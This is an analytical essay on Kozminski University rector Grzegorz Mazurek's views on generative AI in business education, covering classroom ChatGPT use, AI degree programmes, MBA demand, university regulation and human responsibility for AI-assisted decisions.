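Kozminski advised using ChatGPT in class in the hope that students would learn to think more critically. Tymoteusz Doligalski of SGH described one such exercise to Rzeczpospolita. Students look for answers with generative AI, choose the best ones and justify their choice. The justification matters most because students need little knowledge of the subject to pick an answer that sounds good.

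How much of the thinking students leave to AI probably matters more than whether they use it. PKA warned that students can produce finished work without processing the information deeply, and urged universities to protect room for intellectual effort. Having students question a chatbot's answer is therefore probably safer than letting them hand in a polished version of it.

Pyrka told Rzeczpospolita that AI may do the calculations or analyse large data sets for a research paper, but a person has to interpret the results. He objects most to leaving the writing to AI in the social sciences and humanities, where constructing a text is closely connected with thinking. Much of Kozminski's teaching is in the social sciences, so its lecturers have reason to be careful about which parts of an assignment they let students use ChatGPT for.

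Olkiewicz made a related point in his October speech, according to Nauka w Polsce. He said AI tools can give incomplete or wrong answers very convincingly, so students must be able to verify the result, judge how credible the data are and see the limits of the method. That takes some knowledge of the subject, so a first-year student may get less out of criticising a chatbot than one who is about to graduate.

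These are educators' judgements, and they don't establish whether students learn more in a class that uses ChatGPT or whether such a class better prepares them for the future Mazurek had in mind. A student might learn slightly less marketing in a course with AI and still leave better prepared for a job that requires using it. To find out, a university would have to test students twice, once on the subject without AI and once on a realistic task with it. Kozminski has enough students to compare sections of a course this way, and the exercises its lecturers were meant to share from 2023 would be an obvious place to start.

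## Mazurek on business education and the university's mission, 2023 to 2026

### ChatGPT and theories of management

On 19 February 2023, five days after the date on Kozminski's first advice about ChatGPT, the *Central European Management Journal* received an article on how the software might affect companies, which it accepted nine days later. Mazurek was the second of eight authors. The first, Pawel Korzynski, also works at Kozminski, and the other six came from universities in Poland, Austria and Lithuania.

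Korzynski, Mazurek and colleagues (2023) asked in *Generative artificial intelligence as a new context for management theories* which theories researchers would need to re-examine once managers used generative AI. They call the article an opinion piece and present no data. They took well-known theories one at a time and reasoned about what ChatGPT could change at the strategic, functional and administrative levels of a manager's work.

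At the strategic level, the analysis begins with Herbert Simon's bounded rationality, the idea that people make imperfect decisions because they have limited information, time and mental capacity. ChatGPT might ease those limits by putting options in order and letting managers search for information in plain language. The analysis then turns to Nonaka and Takeuchi's theory that companies create knowledge by turning what employees know from experience into explicit knowledge and back again. Generative AI could help at every stage, for example by giving scattered teams a shared place to exchange what they know.

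The functional level covers customer service and human resources. A chatbot that answers at any hour might strengthen a company's relationship with its customers, but it was unclear whether customers would accept generative AI for the same reasons they accepted earlier technology, chiefly that it was useful and easy to use. In human resources, Korzynski and colleagues saw a chance to revive Frederick Taylor's scientific management, which sought to raise productivity by standardising work, because software can do routine jobs such as screening CVs faster than people can. At the administrative level, they discussed Max Weber's theory of bureaucracy and the distinction between automation, in which a machine takes over a task, and augmentation, in which a person and a machine do it together. Automation suits tasks such as handling invoices, while augmentation is better for complex problems, though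 using either tends to lead to more of the other.

Most of these claims are about what may happen, and a few have weak support. Korzynski and colleagues expected older people to be less willing to use generative AI in decisions, and wrote that men like using new technologies, based on studies from 2003 to 2012 about other technology. They also barely discussed errors. A manager who lacks time to gather information also lacks time to check ChatGPT's answers, so the tool could add false information to a decision as easily as useful options.

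The article contains almost nothing about teaching. The introduction cites an editorial in *Science* predicting that ChatGPT would change education, and the discussion of knowledge inside companies includes a model of how people learn from experience. The closest the article comes to teaching is a passage on how generative AI might help train staff by giving them access to online courses and recommending the ones that fit their skills. That should interest a business school, because a company with such a tool may buy less training from outside.

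The research that Korzynski and colleagues called for came slowly. In *What We Do Not Know*, Mackenzie et al. (2025) reviewed work on GPT models in business and management up to March 2025. They found so few studies that they gave up on statistical analysis and examined each study's content instead.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Law, and Ethics*, an article he wrote alone at about the same time, Mazurek (2023) suggested adding AI tools to the curriculum, much as universities already teach research methods. He also wrote that ChatGPT may draft a contract or a court submission, but a human must finalise and approve it. One reason was professional liability and ethics, and the other was that even the most advanced language models couldn't reason, set priorities or draw conclusions. The second reason is weaker now, because later models reason much better than the ChatGPT of early 2023. The first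 doesn't depend on what the software can do, and he returned to it in 2026.

### Kozminski's AI programmes and posts

Kozminski has meanwhile built much of its teaching around AI. Its sponsored article in Foreign Policy mentions degrees in management and artificial intelligence, and Mazurek directs the MBA in digital transformation and AI. Students of the Master in Management can choose a major in AI. Kozminski University's *Artificial Intelligence in Business Major* describes training in deep learning and in programming machine-learning systems in Python, alongside business courses on running AI projects and on "algorithmic management", or managing through automated systems. The university aims the major at people with two to four years' experience in the technology sector, and practitioners teach more than 60% of the courses.

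Working students can take the major part-time and mostly online, with two compulsory three-day sessions on campus each semester. They must take their exams, including the final diploma exam, in Warsaw. This is a sensible precaution, since a lecturer can't see what software a student has open at home. The major runs only if at least 17 people sign up.

The European Union partly funds the major through a project called "A New School for a New World", which was Mazurek's motto when he became rector. Aleksandra Przegalinska and Monika Sońta lead the major, however, and Przegalinska says its purpose is to make more people confident in using AI. Kozminski University's *Strategy & Innovation Management in the Age of AI* presents another major, in which a lecturer teaches students to combine AI with creativity and practical business sense.

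Sylwia Hałas-Dej, the dean of Kozminski's executive business school, by contrast, told Rzeczpospolita in October 2026 that AI can't be only a separate module and should come up in strategy, finance, marketing, operations, human resources and risk management. Her approach would reach students who never choose an AI course, but it requires lecturers in all those subjects to know the technology well.

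Przegalinska was vice-rector for international cooperation when she commented on the 2023 recommendations. By December 2025 she was vice-rector for innovation and AI, according to Kozminski University's *Prof. Aleksandra Przegalińska awarded AI Visionary of the Year* (2025). The new post gives staff someone to take AI questions to, but it hasn't so far led to published rules that replace the 2023 advice.

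In his foreword to Kozminski University's *Year Book 2024*, Mazurek gave two examples of new programmes that respond to the challenges of the modern world, and neither was about AI. One combined management with sociology, and the other was about sustainable business.

Mazurek does not always speak for Kozminski on AI. Franjo Mlinaric, whose case for the EU's AI Act as an opportunity for universities appeared earlier, made the university's contribution to the closing report of the first AI in Higher Education Summit, held in Paris on 17–18 March 2026. According to Kozminski University (2026), the report, which ESCP Business School prepared, lists five tensions that will shape the debate about universities, including one between the speed of adoption and trust in the institution. Mazurek had claimed a year before that a business school could have both speed and trust.

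### Vinyl records and the demand for business education

Mazurek made the claim in an interview with Poets&Quants, an American news site about business schools. In *Kozminski University's Grzegorz Mazurek On The Challenges Facing Business Education*, Byrne (2025) asked him about falling birth rates, funding cuts, tuition fees and competition from companies that train their own staff. None of the questions was about AI, and Mazurek mentioned it only once, in a list of disruptions that also included digital transformation, environmental and social demands on companies, and geopolitical shifts.

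Mazurek said managers need more education as uncertainty and innovation in business increase, but they won't always want it as a long degree. He said selling a two-year MBA or a three-year bachelor's degree is becoming like selling vinyl records or CDs, "still relevant, but no longer the only viable format". He argued that schools should therefore sell education as a service, in many formats, under a brand that people trust. In his view, they need freedom to experiment, so regulators should avoid excessive interference.

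Applications have risen, as he would expect. Rzeczpospolita's *AI nie zaszkodziła studiom MBA. Jest wręcz przeciwnie* (2026) ("AI hasn't harmed MBA studies, quite the contrary") reports that the Graduate Management Admission Council, an association of business schools, counted 7% more applications to management programmes worldwide in 2025. The Financial Times put the growth for MBAs alone at 2%. These figures don't show that AI was the cause. People also go back to school when good jobs are scarce, and one person can apply to several schools.

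Mazurek said that Kozminski's recruitment was growing across undergraduate, postgraduate and MBA programmes. The university's rounded totals, about 9,000 students in October 2021 and 8,000 in 2025, don't obviously fit this. He could still be right, because the totals may cover different groups and recruitment counts only new students. The outlook is worse for Poland as a whole. In Rzeczpospolita's *Rektorzy o swoich uczelniach* (2025), a supplement in which universities present themselves, SGH's vice-rector Andrzej Zawistowski named the falling number of students as a challenge for higher education. He also expected universities to offer more lifelong learning, which is roughly Mazurek's remedy.

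More demand for education needn't mean more demand for business schools. In a PwC survey from August 2026, 86% of 1,000 senior managers in American finance said that for many new employees, completed AI training was worth more than an MBA. PwC sells advice on AI, and "many" allows for plenty of exceptions, but finance is one of the main employers of MBA graduates. If the managers meant what they said, people uncertain about AI could choose a software company's course over Kozminski. Mazurek told Byrne that he didn't see industry training as a threat to top schools, and that Kozminski already uses outside material such as LinkedIn Learning.

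I find his comparison with vinyl records the weakest step.

Streaming displaced records because it delivered the same songs more conveniently, but a short course doesn't deliver the same thing as an MBA. In July 2026 the research firm BGR Quantic surveyed 1,048 specialists and managers aged 30 or older who were planning or considering an MBA. About 51% said the degree had gained value in the age of AI. The main advantages they named included exchanging experience with senior managers, meeting people from other industries and making contacts among decision-makers. Students get these by spending a long time with the same classmates, so a two-day workshop offers much less of them.

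Krakow University of Economics' business school commissioned that survey, and the respondents were already interested in an MBA, so 51% is not strong support for the degree. Only one in five would recommend a classic programme, while nearly 44% preferred an MBA with a strong AI component. They wanted different content, which supports the case for Kozminski's AI programmes more than the case for shorter formats.

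Some students want only a short course. Rzeczpospolita's *Uczelnie coraz bardziej elastyczne* (2026) ("Universities more and more flexible") describes students who enrol for a degree, pay for one semester, learn the programming they came for and leave. A microcredential, a certificate for a short course, would suit them better than an unfinished degree. But Piotr Mikiewicz, a sociologist of education, doubts that employers will soon value microcredentials. Companies he studied in Lower Silesia were so short of workers that they would hire people and train them themselves. He thinks the certificates could matter more where competition for jobs is stronger, or for people returning to work after a long break.

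When Byrne asked him about affordability, Mazurek proposed scholarships, company sponsorship and income from universities' investments. He didn't mention that shorter courses could also be cheaper for students.

The trusted brand has to unite all these formats. Mazurek said companies choose Kozminski over ordinary training firms for its prestige, faculty, contacts, research and independence. Paweł Urbański, who runs Warsaw University of Technology's business school, told Rzeczpospolita that candidates increasingly consider a programme's practical value, not only the prestige of the diploma.

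Generative AI creates another problem for the brand that Mazurek didn't raise with Byrne. A school's name on a certificate has value only if the school knows what the holder can do. A thesis supervisor has months to find that out, while the teacher of a 25-hour course may meet a participant a few times and then receive a project that ChatGPT could have written. The more short courses a school sells, the more it needs quick and reliable assessment. Mazurek did see the related problem that accreditors and ranking agencies struggle to judge quality outside traditional degrees. He could raise it on the EQUIS Steering Committee, where he is a member.

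### The case for and against regulation

Mazurek told Byrne that public universities often lack the flexibility to adapt, and that ministries might restrict private ones because public universities fear competition. He said that if the rules became too strict, top universities would move away from degrees toward less regulated formats.

The complaint about flexibility has some truth to it. Olkiewicz, of the public University of Wrocław, said in Rzeczpospolita's 2025 supplement that procurement rules can stretch the purchase of a computer on a foreign grant to several months. But public universities have launched the kind of courses that Mazurek recommends. Warsaw University of Technology's business school offers a one-year *MBA Artificial Intelligence and Digital Transformation*, the tenth edition of a programme that used to have only digital transformation in its name. Uniwersytet Ekonomiczny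 we Wrocławiu (2025), Wrocław's public economics university, promotes short, partly online courses in which participants assess their own skills and then choose a path, and gives AI as an example of the rapid change behind them. The University of Lodz has a 25-hour course on using AI in teaching. These examples make it hard to argue that public ownership prevents such courses, though they don't show how long the universities took to set them up.

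Mazurek also has an interest in lighter rules, because he is responsible for the finances of a private school that could then launch new courses faster. When he gave the interview, he had just joined the team preparing a higher education strategy for the science minister, so he could put his case to the government directly. He named no restriction that a ministry had proposed, which makes his warning difficult to assess.

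The case for regulation is that students and employers can't easily judge a course before they pay for it or rely on it. The scandal over the sale of MBA diplomas at Collegium Humanum, a private Warsaw school, showed Poland the harm this can cause. An MBA could help its holder get a seat on the supervisory board of a state-owned company, so worthless diplomas harmed others besides the people who bought them. Rzeczpospolita has since reported on draft rules under which not every MBA would count towards a board seat, and experience of running a large company would count in a candidate's favour.

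Honest schools gain from such rules, because every fake MBA makes a real one less credible. A rector whose school relies on a trusted brand has good reason to want strict checks on who may award degrees. He also has reason to want some checks on short courses, especially if he is right that universities would move into them to escape regulation. The Council of the European Union recommends that a microcredential state what skills the holder gained, how the school assessed them and how much work the course took. This would give employers much of what they need without requiring a ministry to approve every new course.

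In his 2023 article on law, Mazurek accepted that the legal industry would need some regulation of AI and new standards of professional liability. In 2025 he objected to restrictions on what universities may offer, but this doesn't conflict with Mlinaric's favourable view of the AI Act.

### Wisdom, courage and responsibility

When Mazurek opened the academic year on 7 October 2025, he said that "a university is not only a place for collecting facts", according to Kozminski University (2025). He said its role was to combine knowledge with wisdom, which he defined as the ability to use knowledge ethically and responsibly. He wanted the university to give students the strength to "walk through life upright".

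The university's account of the address doesn't mention AI. Mazurek had been telling students to doubt and question since 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so his remark about facts may not have been a response to it. Olkiewicz devoted his inaugural address a year later to AI in teaching, Nauka w Polsce reported.

The address is also hard to reconcile with part of the Poets&Quants interview. A short course can teach a manager to use a new tool, but judgement and ethics probably take longer to teach, and a school that responds quickly to the market may not find many customers for them. Rafał Matera, the rector of the University of Lodz, said in Rzeczpospolita's supplement that a university's role is to give young people the means to think for themselves, not to chase the labour market, and that it should arrange everything else around that role. Mazurek would probably agree about independent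 thinking, but in April he had said that business schools must operate like the businesses they study.

Mazurek spoke about AI on 5 November 2026, at a Warsaw forum on business education in the age of AI. Nauka w Polsce's *Rektorzy* (2026) reports that the rectors discussed what future leaders will need, and that Mazurek added courage. He said that AI gives us many possibilities, but we humans make the decisions and are responsible for them.

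Mazurek's remark is only partly true as a description of companies. Suppose software rejects 900 of 1,000 job applicants and a manager chooses one of the remaining 100. The manager made the final choice, but the software made most of the decisions. Mazurek and his co-authors had foreseen this sort of use in 2023. His remark is more convincing as a principle about responsibility. The company chose the software and set its criteria, so it can't blame the program for rejecting good candidates. Courage matters because accepting a recommendation is easier than overruling it and risking being wrong alone.

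Among the other speakers, Piotr Wachowiak, the rector of SGH, expected future leaders to cope better with complexity and to be more empathetic. Marek Kośny of Wrocław's economics university thought managers wouldn't be able to function without AI, and said his university concentrates on building cooperation, which no AI platform can provide. Kośny's prediction makes Mazurek's principle more demanding, because a manager who can't work without AI will often be answering for decisions they couldn't have reached, or perhaps fully checked, on their own.

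Alojzy Nowak, the rector of the University of Warsaw, told a room of business educators that successful leaders very often have no training in management, and that how universities teach matters more than what they teach. If he is right, a new AI module won't do much by itself to produce the managers Mazurek described. Hałas-Dej says Kozminski's MBA students learn to plan the use of AI in a company, judge whether it makes business sense and consider who is responsible. A lecturer could take this further by giving students a seriously flawed AI recommendation and having each of them accept or reject it and defend the decision in front of the class.
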